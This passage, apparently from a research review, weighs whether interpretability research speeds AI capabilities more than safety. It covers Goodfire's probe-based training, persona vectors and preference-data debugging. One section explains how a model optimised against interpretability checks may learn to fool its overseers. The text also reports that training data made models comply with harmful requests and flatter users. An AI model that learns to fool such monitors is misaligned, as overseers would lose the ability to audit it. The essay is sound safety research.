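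The best reply to the argument from numbers came from another commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post, who argued that publishing an interpretability result improves the relative position of safety because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. Suppose capabilities researchers have 1,000 useful methods, safety researchers have 10, and every method is worth the same. A new method that both can use adds 0.1% to the first collection and 10% to the second. Safety can therefore gain more in relative terms even if nearly everyone who uses the method works on capabilities.

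The reply is convincing for ordinary findings, but it fails for an insight that improves many existing methods at once, or replaces them, as the transformer did. The relevant crowd can also be smaller than the whole field. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* gives the example of robustness, a model's ability to cope with unusual inputs. A leading machine learning conference had only about 50 papers on it in 2022, so one good paper was a noticeable share. Fewer still concerned the kind of robustness that matters for very powerful AI. The post's figure of about 10 for the effective crowd is little more than an intuition, but the point behind it is sound. Safety researchers choose topics because they expect them to matter for powerful systems, so they are more likely than most to be early to something important. The post's main example is training on human preferences,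 which people worked on for alignment before others used it for profit.

### Charbel-Raphaël's objection and his later doubts

Charbel-Raphaël brought these arguments together in August 2023, in a long critique of the ways interpretability was supposed to reduce risk. He argued that developers would find advanced interpretability easier to use for making models cheaper to run than for supervising them better. He thought the research would be too dangerous to publish by the time it became useful. He also argued that interpretability was already speeding up capabilities, because understanding induction heads had led to better architectures.

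Charbel-Raphaël also gave the example of the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activations at an intermediate layer to show what token the model would predict if it stopped there. Safety researchers might hope to use it to watch a model's reasoning. He pointed to a paper that used a very similar method to make models run faster. If the prediction has settled by an early layer, a developer can skip the later ones. But he noted that the paper did not cite the logit lens. People interested in speed may therefore have found the method by themselves, in which case interpretability research did not speed up capabilities here.

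Rohin Shah replied that the dual-use objection applies to any technique for building aligned models and so gives no special reason to avoid interpretability. This seems at least partly right, since a model that does what it is told is easier to sell. Anyone who thinks the objection is decisive would have to give up most technical alignment work or show that interpretability has a worse ratio of safety benefit to capability gain than the alternatives.

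Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed his own post claim by claim and roughly estimated how likely each was to be correct. He gave 10% to 30% to the claim that interpretability could be harmful because successful safety work would also help capabilities, and less than 10% to the claim that useful interpretability would be too dangerous to publish. He wrote that sparse autoencoders, if they became useful, would probably not boost capabilities much, and that it seemed easier to delete capabilities with interpretability than to add them. He was unsure whether the research was already helping capabilities. It had produced an architecture, but he doubted that this would matter much compared with simply using more compute.

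His one large exception was that he would not be very surprised if interpretability led to a completely new way of building models with much less data.

This review is weak evidence against proportionality. Charbel-Raphaël had become more hopeful about the safety uses of interpretability, largely because sparse autoencoders worked better than he expected, but less worried about its effect on capabilities. If safety benefits and capability gains were strictly proportional, his worries should have risen with his hopes. This is only one person's opinion, but he had argued the other side at length and had no obvious reason to soften his position.

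### Whether rising together settles the order

Suppose strict proportionality is true after all. Let *u* be the level of understanding, and let the benefit to safety be *su* and the effect on capabilities *cu*, where *s* and *c* are constants. Suppose the safety benefit matters once it reaches *S\**, perhaps the point at which a deception detector becomes reliable, and the effect on capabilities matters once it reaches *C\**. Safety comes first if

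$$\frac{S^*}{s} < \frac{C^*}{c}$$

Proportionality fixes the ratio of *s* to *c*, but not the values of *S\** and *C\**. Building the detector might take a level of 30 and finding a better architecture a level of 50, or the reverse. Hobbhahn and Chan's claim therefore does not imply Soares's, which also requires the safety threshold to be higher than the capabilities threshold, with both measured in understanding. Lucius's standard of a handwritten GPT-2 amounts to a guess that the safety threshold is very high.

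Gooen and Shovelain modeled such thresholds in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* in 2015, before the debate about interpretability. In their example, people need 2,000 units of safety research to build a safe general AI, but only 200 units of capabilities research to build an unsafe one. Every safety project also produces some capabilities research. If nobody else worked on capabilities, a safe AI would become possible first as long as each unit of safety research produced less than 0.1 units of capabilities research.

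But other people do work on capabilities, so time matters too. The thresholds in the table are still Gooen and Shovelain's, but the rates are invented, including the 8 units of capabilities research that everyone else produces each year.

| Safety research per year | Leak per unit of safety research | Safety threshold reached | Capabilities threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 20 years | 25 years |
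| 100 | 0.05 | 20 years | 15.4 years |
| 200 | 0.05 | 10 years | 11.1 years |

In the second row, a leak of 0.05 puts capabilities first, even though it is only half the limit that applied when nobody else was working. In the third row, researchers leak at the same rate per unit but work twice as fast, and safety comes first again. The order differs even though proportionality holds with the same ratio in both rows. Slow, careful research can be worse than fast research with the same side effects, because it gives everyone else more time.

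The model assumes that progress towards each threshold has no effect until the threshold is reached, so safety work is worthless until the last unit is complete. Gooen accepted in the comments that this was the model's most controversial assumption. Partial benefits, such as catching ordinary faults, would favour Olah's view. The model also assumes that all units are equally hard to produce. Gooen and Shovelain mention that capabilities research may already face diminishing returns, which would make the safety threshold easier to reach than it appears from the raw numbers.

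The nuclear comparison has the same limitation. Reactors and bombs share their basic physics, but that did not determine which would come first. The first reactor ran in December 1942 and the first bomb test took place in July 1945, although the reactor's builders were working towards the bomb. The order depended on how much more engineering each required once the physics was known. For interpretability, the equivalent question is how much more work it would take to turn a good explanation of a model into a reliable safety check, and how much to use the same explanation to build a better model.

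## The argument that the effect on capabilities is too small to matter

If interpretability gives engineers almost nothing they can use, it matters little whether its benefits come before the harm or along with it. Several researchers hold this view and think interpretability needs no special caution, because the people who build models have learned so little from it by any route. Olah's argument instead depends on principled design staying far behind, so he would have to reconsider if principled design caught up. Richard, who gave only his first name when Hobbhahn and Chan collected opinions for *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, thought it straightforwardly good to publish almost all of this work.

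Most of these statements date from 2023. Later sections examine cases that bear on them, including attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of a head's attention despite carrying little relevant content.

### A challenge to name one advance

In *Request* (2023), Soares asked people to stop pushing the frontier of AI capabilities for its own sake and suggested they study how modern systems work instead. A commenter objected that the two kinds of research can't be cleanly separated, because good interpretability would provide debugging tools of a kind "known to be very useful for capability progress".

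Another commenter picked up on the word "known" and asked for one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency (interpretability) research had decisively influenced. The commenter described the track record as differential progress with "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". This commenter appears to be Dan Hendrycks. Posting as Dan H, an account that links to his website, Hendrycks made the same case in similar words, saying he could not name a time when a state-of-the-art model's gain in accuracy had come from interpretability.

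Someone answered him with Hyena, a successor to the design in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. The Hyena paper also cites the work on induction heads. But that person added that Hyena might allow much longer inputs "if" it worked as well as its paper claimed. In 2023 Hyena was a promising design but not yet a state-of-the-art advance, so it did not meet his challenge.

Its terms are demanding, though. A finding that brought an advance forward by a few months, or that was one of five ideas behind it, would not count as decisive. Outsiders also would not hear of a finding that a company used but kept secret.

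Hendrycks also thought people should settle such questions by measurement, since conceptual arguments could not separate safety from capabilities. He meant the test from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, with a safety score such as how well a method detects Trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). He applied it to other people's safety work too. Writing as Dan H, he complained that he had seen no empirical demonstration that one line of research on adversarial examples for text models could keep its externalities small.

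He treated the results as provisional. Work on adversarial robustness makes models harder to fool with altered inputs, but it lowers their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. He wrote that if this work ever became the best way to raise that accuracy, many capabilities researchers would take it up, and safety researchers should then work on something else.

A researcher who had done early work on training models from human feedback disagreed with the aim of zero externalities. In his view the value of a project is roughly

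$$S - X\,T$$

where *S* is the progress on safety, *T* the acceleration of capabilities, and *X* the rate at which one should trade them. A project with 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities is then better than one with 1 and 0 whenever *X* is below 9. He also pointed out that unreliable models hold back many products, so making models more reliable has commercial effects that benchmark scores may not show. Hendrycks accepted that safety sells, but thought this effect very small next to that of working on capabilities directly.

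None of this gets round the difficulty that interpretability research often produces no new model to score.

### What engineers get out of it

Stephen Casper suspected that a lot of mechanistic interpretability might not matter much to engineers, whether they cared about safety or capabilities. In a May 2023 podcast interview with Filan, he said the field did not reliably produce tools for finding and fixing problems in models, although it had some good proofs of concept.

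Casper explained this by dividing the work into two steps. A researcher first comes up with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses, then tests whether the network really computes it. He thought researchers were making progress on the testing, but he compared finding the hypothesis to program synthesis, in which a computer has to write a program from a description of what it should do. That problem is notoriously hard, and researchers had avoided this difficulty by choosing very simple problems, where a person can guess the algorithm. Filan objected that researchers also have all the network's weights, which makes the job more like translating a program from one language to another. Casper agreed that this helps, but he still didn't expect people studying toy problems by hand to get much further without a lot of automation.

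In 2025 a commenter gave another explanation, that useful ideas about capabilities mostly come from a different level of abstraction than mechanistic interpretability studies. The commenter could not discuss current examples "for obvious reasons", which suggests a job at an AI company, but older examples fit the argument. Chinchilla corrected a mistake in how earlier researchers had budgeted training data. Momentum, a standard way to smooth the steps of training, came from intuitions about classical optimisation. The designers of the transformer thought about where computer hardware was heading and tried to do as much as possible in parallel. The commenter compared mechanistic interpretability to running an economy by befriending a random sample of citizens and learning everything they do, which would teach you something useful, but less than studying interest rates would.

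The commenter thought interpretability might produce insights about capabilities as it started to work, but expected it to be much less efficient than working on capabilities directly. They argued that it is hard to advance a field by accident when a hundred very capable, well-resourced people are trying to do it on purpose.

Someone on the other side of that exchange worried that better interpretability helps capabilities researchers form good hunches faster. In 2023, two commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post tried to turn a similar disagreement into a bet. One said that Olah's articles were among the most common readings in machine learning courses, so people clearly thought they made for better engineers. The other replied that teachers choose them because they are interesting and well presented, and that working engineers need advice on debugging and software libraries. This sceptic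 put the odds at about four to one against any interpretability article by Olah being among the ten works good engineers recommend most often. The first commenter would bet on Olah only if he stood to win twice his stake. These odds imply chances of roughly 20% and something like a third, a smaller gap than their arguments suggested.

### Readable models usually perform worse

Casper told Filan that making networks more interpretable usually makes them perform worse. He gave the example of networks trained on images altered to fool them, which tend to be easier to interpret but do somewhat worse on ordinary images.

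A 2019 experiment that Casper described suggests why. Researchers altered images very slightly so that a network mistook each one for some other class, then relabelled the images to match the mistake. Nearly all of them looked mislabelled to a person. But a new network trained only on these images could classify ordinary ones reasonably well. The faint patterns that fooled the first network must therefore carry real information about what is in a picture, even though people cannot see them. A network restricted to patterns that people can see cannot use that information.

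Casper inferred that publishing might be especially important for techniques with this trade-off, since anyone who adopts them gets a model that is easier to understand and, if anything, less capable. He said it was easy to constrain a network until it was useless, but there was probably a good compromise between interpretability and capability, and few people had tried combining techniques to find it.

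The trade-off applies only when researchers change a model, not when they study an ordinary one and publish what they find, as Olsson and colleagues did with induction heads. Worse performance also gives developers a reason not to use these techniques for safety, so under this argument, interpretability looks harmless partly because developers seem less likely to use it.

### The Bitter Lesson

Chan thought that advances inspired by interpretability would tend not to last. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) had presented *Hungry Hungry Hippos* as a real example of interpretability research speeding up capabilities, which had been a mostly theoretical worry. Chan replied that researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but as far as he knew, none of these had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or persisted as models grew. He added that "The Bitter Lesson"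 applies to almost all attempts to build additional structure into neural networks.

"The Bitter Lesson" is a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Sutton says most researchers have worked as if the available computation were constant. If it were, using human knowledge of the problem would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But he says massively more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Sutton concludes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run".

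Suppose an engineer adds a component that compares tokens with each other, and a small model then performs as well as one trained with twice the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 2. If a model a hundred times larger learns to compare tokens without the component, the gain at that scale falls to 1, which means the component no longer improves performance.

When asked which additions had survived besides attention, Chan listed residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output so that information can pass through many layers), layer normalisation (which rescales the activations) and better positional encodings (which mark each token's position in the text). Nearly every large language model uses these. A claim about "almost all" additions therefore allows for a few exceptions that changed the whole field.

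In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) uses positional encodings to argue against applying the Bitter Lesson to interpretability. Early transformers gave each position in the input its own fixed code. Researchers studied what the models had learned, found the limits of this scheme and designed others that made very long inputs possible. Potts argues that making models bigger while keeping the old codes would not have been enough, and that the new schemes required no human theory of language. He calls this interpretability "in a broad sense", which also includes free-form analysis that relies on intuition and experiment, so his list of successes is bound to be longer than one limited to work that explains a model's internal workings.

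Still, Potts has found a weakness in the argument. Sutton warns against building human ideas about a problem into a system, but an interpretability finding can reveal something unexpected that the network does. The best response may then be to remove an obstacle to scaling.

Sutton's lesson can also be disputed. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a hard reading, that scale is all you need, from a soft one, that methods based on human knowledge have historically lost to methods based on computation. Chan's claim depends only on the soft reading, but a historical pattern can have exceptions. Rogers also suggests that language models may work because of the scale of the human data they learn from, not just computation. That would make them a poorer example of the lesson, though it would not show that interpretability improves them.

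### Few interpretability researchers, many others

The argument that a shared method helps a small field relatively more than a large one also applies to people. A commenter from the University of Melbourne pointed out that the academics who could do interpretability research mostly have the skills for capabilities research too, and will publish one or the other. The commenter expected that if colleagues who write many papers for the big machine learning conferences switched to interpretability, they would choose topics useful for both interpretability and capabilities, but thought even this would be progress. Nanda also saw it as a win when capabilities researchers moved to interpretability.

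James Payor replied to a related point that a striking paper on transformer circuits may draw some readers into interpretability, but it also inspires others to build better architectures, as with Hyena. He preferred workshops where the organisers choose whom to invite. Nobody in the discussion had figures for how many readers do either.

The researcher who had worked on human feedback gave a rough estimate of the total effect. If 10% of all AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about capabilities, he would expect them to speed up progress by less than 1%. He thought that even adding 10% more capabilities researchers would speed it up by only about 3%, because people get in each other's way and much depends on compute. A commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought that publication norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by something like 10%. If an advance is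 ten years away, a 1% increase in speed brings it forward by about five weeks, and a 10% increase by about eleven months. Both figures are guesses, and the argument that the effect is too small to matter depends on which is closer to the truth.

### What a clean record can show

Casper doubted whether engineers need mechanistic interpretability for safety work as well as for capabilities work. Another commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post agreed that current interpretability had close to no capabilities externalities, but only "because it is not good yet". This fits the view that its effects on safety and capabilities grow together.

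People still offer this reassurance, though it also weakens the case for safety benefits. In 2025 one commenter was not worried about capability gains from mechanistic interpretability, simply because they did not expect it to work very well. Potts thinks interpretability has improved models many times but admits that he has no success story for safety.

Compare two hypotheses. On one, interpretability will never do much for capabilities. On the other, it will do a lot once it works well, which it does not yet. Both predict a clean record so far, so the record gives almost no reason to prefer one to the other:

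$$\frac{P(\text{clean record} \mid \text{never helps})}{P(\text{clean record} \mid \text{helps once it works})} \approx 1$$

Rare breakthroughs weaken the evidence further. Hobbhahn and Chan noted that a few research findings have most of the impact, and warned that five harmless minor publications are weak evidence that a major one would be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one interpretability finding in 200 brings powerful AI forward by a year and the rest have no effect. Fifty findings then bring it forward by three months on average, but there is about a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰) that none of them is a breakthrough and the record shows no effect. In general, *n* findings without a breakthrough rule out, with 95% confidence, only breakthrough rates above about 3/*n*, which is 6% for fifty findings.

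Chan accepted this even though he thought the record was clean. Because so few advances last, he wrote, each case is very weak evidence, but one that did last could have a very large effect. He therefore thought *Hungry Hungry Hippos* should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. Benefits to safety may also be heavy-tailed, so the same caution applies to a short list of safety successes.

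Someone who sees no special reason for caution can answer that all this is true of any basic research. Casper made this point about insights into machine learning generally. A commenter argued by analogy with physics that it made sense to withhold particular results that could help build a fission bomb, but that withholding physics in general because it might somehow lead to a bomb would achieve basically nothing. The commenter's opponent saw no reason to presume that interpretability research was safer than other machine learning research, and said that anyone who wanted to build general AI as fast as possible would do a good amount of interpretability work.

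The physics comparison is a fair reason not to treat all interpretability papers as hazardous, but it depends on researchers noticing when a result has become specific enough to worry about. Researchers may also be trying harder to get such results. Potts wrote his essay for a 2025 meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised on the field's next five years, and he advised his colleagues to achieve more concrete successes in improving models and to diversify away from AI safety.

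## The argument for designing models from an understanding of them

Potts's advice to improve more models makes sense to people who welcome capability gains as long as they come from understanding the models. Developers will keep making models stronger by one method or another, and these people expect models that developers understand to be easier to control.

Olah held a version of this view in 2019. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger explains that deliberate design would also tell researchers more about how their models fail. Olah expected a larger effect on the field's habits. At the time, developers thought it normal to know nothing about how a model worked inside. He used a comparison with bridges to suggest that this could change, because developers who understood half of a model might start to worry about the other half.

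Olah wanted much of the field to catalogue what existing models do instead of building new ones, for example by listing the circuits that recur across networks. Universities and conferences mostly rewarded new benchmark records, so he founded *Distill*, a journal where researchers could get academic credit for explanations and visualisations. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to trace pathways through complicated organisms.

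Rohin Shah defended the same preference in the comments, describing it as ordinary engineering. Matthew Barnett replied, in the thread under *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, that he had thought the usual worry about capabilities was about gains that bring essentially no greater understanding, such as those from more compute. On his reading, the two views conflict less than they seem to. A team that improves its model by finding and repairing a fault also learns something about how such models fail, whereas a team that gets the same improvement by doubling its compute learns little about the model.

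But developers can do both, and they may understand a repair while understanding very little of the model that contains it. Fu and colleagues knew why they added the two missing abilities, but ordinary training produced the rest of their model.

### Goodfire's intentional design

The interpretability company Goodfire has made the most explicit attempt to put the idea into practice. Thomas McGrath set out its programme in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). He complains that developers find out what a model has learned only after they have trained it. Intentional design means using interpretability tools during training to see what each example would change in the model, and choosing which changes to keep.

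In McGrath's example, a developer trains a model on text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. For each training example, the training procedure computes a gradient, which shows what small changes would make the output less wrong. McGrath compares this gradient with the features of a sparse autoencoder to see which features the training example would strengthen. Some concern arithmetic, which may be all the developer wants, while others concern pirate speech, encouraging language, or sentences that begin with "So".

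Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not work, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model learns another way to produce it. McGrath's principle is "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation computes the gradient), so the developer should change the training so that it no longer rewards pirate speech.

Wei Dai, another commenter in 2019, worried that giving a model feedback on its internal process would amount to "programming by nudging", a very inefficient way to write a program. McGrath says Goodfire wants to put more computation into guiding training, not to write networks by hand or build in human rules of thumb. He thinks this is consistent with the Bitter Lesson.

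McGrath hopes that a person will be able to explain in words what a model got wrong, so that it learns from far fewer examples. He hopes the same tools will let developers control which values and habits training instils. He also expects developers to get dramatically more from the compute they use. If the programme achieves this, it will speed up AI capabilities.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in that success. Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026) reports that the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and it is building these methods into Silico, a platform for companies that train models. McGrath writes that Goodfire wants to speed up alignment methods and scientific discovery, and is not trying to create superintelligence through self-improving AI, but its customers may have other aims.

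### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Goodfire's proof of concept concerns hallucination, in which a model states something false as though it were a fact. Training against hallucination is expensive, because someone, or another model, has to look up every claim. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, took the reward from a model's own activations instead. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Their method has five steps:

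1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picks out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and uses web search to label each one as supported or hallucinated.
2. The researchers train one probe to locate claims from Gemma's activations, and another to estimate the probability that a claim is hallucinated.
3. When that probability is high, Gemma sees the claim again in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response.
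4. Two more probes, which the researchers trained on Gemini's grades, estimate whether a retraction or a correction has resolved the problem.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts Gemma's weights to make responses with a high reward more likely.

The reward is a product of three scores:

$$R = \text{legibility} \times \text{relevance} \times p_{\text{resolved}}$$

The original Gemma writes a judgment of whether the response is readable and on topic, and a probe estimates the probability that the response fixed the hallucination. The reward multiplies these scores, so a fluent response that leaves the hallucination in place scores low. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma, not those of the model being trained.

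Probes are useful because Gemma's activations contain information that its words do not. In a test without any training, Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each hallucination from the original model, then chose among them using either the probes or the scores Gemma gave its own responses. The probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often. Using the probes to compute the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search, although Gemini had first labelled the data for the probes.

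The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of every 100 that the original model would have produced, training prevented 10. The system prevented another 35 by inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the model hallucinate less in the rest of the answer. The corrections and retractions directly resolved the other 13.

Only 10 of the 58 percentage points come from the trained model on its own. The other 48 require the probes to run while the model writes, and the full 58% also requires the model to draft 32 responses to each suspect claim. The trained system reached 31% without inserted corrections in the running text, and the original model did about as well without training when it had the monitor and the insertions. Much of the benefit therefore came from monitoring the model rather than redesigning it.

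The monitor still caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model fixed 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest, so about one hallucination in eight became a correct statement. Gemini both supplied the training labels and judged the results, though the researchers checked samples by hand. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the rest of the answer degenerate. The experiment covered only one model and one kind of fault.

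Prasad and colleagues found little change in general capabilities. Across ten standard benchmarks, the largest difference was a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The evidence is weaker for mathematics, because their set-up gave the original Gemma 23.3 on a test where Google reports 83.8. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before, so it had not just become vague.

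This is a success by Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, because the safety measure improved without a gain in general capabilities. Retractions fit that description well, because they make a model better calibrated. Corrections are closer to a capability gain. The model presumably already contained most of the right answers, but users now get answers they would not have got before.

### Predicting what preference data will do

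Developers often train models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and make responses like the chosen one more likely. These pairs can reward things nobody intended, such as longer answers or more emoji. In June 2026, Goodfire applied interpretability to training data to try to predict such effects before training (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026, *Anatomy of Post-Training*).

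The researchers ran both responses in each pair through a model and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features were more active in the chosen one. If features for going along with a risky request are stronger in the chosen responses, the model will probably comply more often after training. The researchers grouped related features, predicted how training on Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 pairs, would change a model, and then trained one on it. The predictions had an R² of 0.9 (1 would be perfect) for features across the whole dataset, and 0.58 for changes tied to a particular kind of prompt. Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, highlights the higher figure.

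Dolci comes from Ai2, which makes the open Olmo models and published enough of its training process for Goodfire to change one part and measure the effect. Training on Dolci made models more willing to answer harmful requests, though its developers presumably wanted to make a good model. The cause was a group of pairs in which the chosen response accepted a fictional excuse for such a request. Other pairs led the model to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions, invent web links on sensitive topics, and write enthusiastic stories about fish that die from the smell of someone's flatulence. A developer would be unlikely to already have a test for the fish stories.

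Bhalla and colleagues compared several repairs. The most consistent one for harmful requests subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

Here *r* is the original reward, *s* measures how strongly a response expresses the unwanted concept, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. If chosen responses score highly partly because they comply with harmful requests, the penalty removes that part of their advantage. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the penalty usually increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the accuracy gained from preference training.

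Narrower habits were harder to remove. Goodfire tried to reduce four, but only invented links became rarer by a statistically significant amount, and Goodfire admits that these remained above their earlier level. Increasing the penalty for flattery in general hardly helped and eventually lowered accuracy.

Whether this work raises capabilities depends on which models are compared. A model trained on Dolci with the penalty is not more accurate than one trained on Dolci without it, though it is more accurate than a model that skipped this stage of training. The interpretability method adds no new ability itself, but a cautious developer who would have rejected Dolci because it weakened refusals can now train on it and release the stronger model.

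### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues developed persona vectors, a related method for controlling character traits, in work with Anthropic in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in plain language. An automated process produces responses that show the trait and others that do not, and takes the difference between their average activations:

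$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Developers can monitor how strongly a model's activations point along *v*, or subtract *v* while the model runs to suppress the trait. They can also use preventative steering, in which they add the vector for a trait such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) during training and remove it when the model goes into use. If the training data contain flattering answers, the added vector already accounts for the flattery, so training is less likely to store it in the weights. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses preventative steering as a baseline for other methods, adding a multiple of the vector at every token.

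Chen and Andy Arditi recommended preventative steering partly because it preserved MMLU scores. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) asked whether those scores could show that the method was harmless. They trained three open models on data that encouraged hallucination and added the hallucination vector at increasing strengths. MMLU scores moved by about two points at most, but the models' responses to harmful requests changed greatly.

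| Model | Harmful requests answered, no steering | Harmful requests answered, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Before steering, this training had raised the hallucination scores to between 89% and 100%, so the vector reduced hallucination somewhat. It changed refusals far more, although it wasn't designed to affect them. Some of that change may have just reversed the effect of the training data, which had made the models much more compliant. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects on safety. On Llama, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one safety test and fell on another.

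Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact numbers may not replicate. But their result shows why unchanged capability scores are not enough to call a model better directed. The models answered fewer harmful requests while their general capabilities stayed the same. That change was welcome, but the developers would have missed it if they had measured only the trait and MMLU.

### More capable or better directed

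A model is more capable if it can do more, and better directed if it does more of what its developers intend with the abilities it has. Olah drew a similar distinction in the 2019 thread. His best candidate for a capabilities success was work on the checkerboard patterns that spoiled some generated images. He found it striking that this work was less about raising a benchmark score and "more about getting models to do what we intend."

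Goodfire's results and persona vectors also mostly concern direction. Some of this work has little to do with safety. Bhalla and colleagues used persona vectors to make a model more playful, which a company might want for a product, though the model also became slightly less accurate.

The distinction becomes less clear once people use a model for long tasks. Suppose a task has *n* steps and the model makes a serious error in each with probability *e*, independently of the others. It finishes without an error with probability

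$$(1 - e)^n$$

A model with a 10% chance of error at each of ten steps succeeds 35% of the time. If better direction cuts the error rate by 58%, to 4.2%, the model succeeds 65% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, since no one has shown that the hallucination result carries over to multi-step tasks. But a model could nearly double the share of long jobs it completes while its scores on short benchmark questions stay flat, and a customer would reasonably call it more capable.

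A more reliable model also sells better, and companies can spend the revenue on larger training runs. Anyone who welcomes capability gains from understanding has to accept these effects. Their argument requires only that such a gain brings more control than an equal gain from scale or trial and error. The hallucination work gives this some support, because the improvement came with a monitor that flags more than half of the remaining errors. Developers who got the same improvement from a larger model would have to build such a monitor separately.

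### Whether understandable parts make an understandable model

Developers might understand every change they make and still not understand the model that results. In 2019 Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah, wrote in the thread under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that the team wanted an interpretable network that could replace the original with no loss of accuracy, and was not interested in approximations. Goodfire's methods rely on much less understanding. A probe can estimate that a claim is probably false without showing how the model came to make it, and Prasad and colleagues say that the mechanisms behind their own results remain elusive.

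Repairs also interact. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, most methods also reduced others, such as emoji and tables. A developer who makes 100 repairs has 4,950 pairs that might affect each other. A related problem is that the parts of a model change their meaning and adapt to one another during training, so an explanation can be out of date before training ends. McGrath counts this among the hardest problems Goodfire faces.

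Defenders can reply, as Hubinger did to Raemon, that the right comparison is with the opaque model developers would otherwise have built. Partial understanding has already helped. Bhalla and colleagues found that repairs based on sparse autoencoder features had fewer side effects on other formatting, although they removed less formatting overall. McGrath adds that there are many options between accepting any algorithm that gives the right outputs and writing the program by hand.

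This is a good answer to anyone who thinks partial understanding is worthless, but it is less convincing on whether developers will know how much they still do not understand. Olah's comparison with bridges holds only if a partial explanation makes the gaps more obvious. A partial explanation could also reassure developers, who might release a model sooner because they can explain the 100 repairs they made to it. None of these experiments measured how developers react.

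### Training and checking with the same tools

Developers can use interpretability tools to train a model or to check it, but training with the tools may make them less reliable for checking. Giving a model feedback on its internal process was third on Olah's list of ways that interpretability could help with safety. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* also quotes a warning he and his co-authors had already published, that if developers optimise a model to look right in their interface, it may end up fooling them.

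If developers reward a model for passing an interpretability check, a pass becomes weaker evidence that the model is sound, just as an exam score is weaker evidence of what pupils know once they have practised on the same questions. Pre-release audits would then be less reliable, so Olah's hope of using interpretability to design models partly conflicts with his hope of using it to audit them.

McGrath calls this a real tension. He suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training tools have to use little compute because developers use them constantly, whereas a final test can be slow and thorough. He concedes that such solutions are still hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model. The most successful tools so far also share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so if one tool gave misleading results about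 a model, the others might too.

Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy, which suggests that training had not made the probes useless, though they add that this might change with more optimisation. Hallucination is a relatively easy case, because Gemini could search the web and confirm that the errors had become rarer. If developers trained a model in the same way to be honest about its aims, they would have nothing comparable to look up and would depend much more on the tools that the training might have compromised.

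## How far principled design lags behind training at scale

The four positions differ on three questions: how far principled design lags behind current methods, whether interpretability findings improve models in the meantime, and whether safety benefits or capability gains arrive first. Olah's argument starts from the size of the lag, but in 2019 he had only an impression of it. Researchers have since published relevant numbers, though none set out to measure the lag itself.

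Compute gives a natural unit. Suppose that current methods need compute *C* to reach some level of performance, and that a model built from what people understand needs *C*ᵤ to match it. The gap in orders of magnitude is

$$G = \log_{10} \frac{C_u}{C}$$

If the ratio fell below one, principled design would have won.

The size of the gap depends on how much of a model has to be "built from what people understand". If understanding one component is enough, Fu and colleagues' hybrid had no gap, since it beat a standard model of about the same size. If every weight had to come from a human explanation, nobody could build even a mediocre language model, and the ratio would be undefined. The available measurements come from cases in between, where researchers limit a trained model to parts that people can read, or work out how much of its behaviour they can explain.

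### Putting readable features into GPT-4

The earliest of these estimates comes from OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). The team trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations at a layer near the end of the network. They then ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real activations, so that the later layers received only the information those features captured. With this substitution, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

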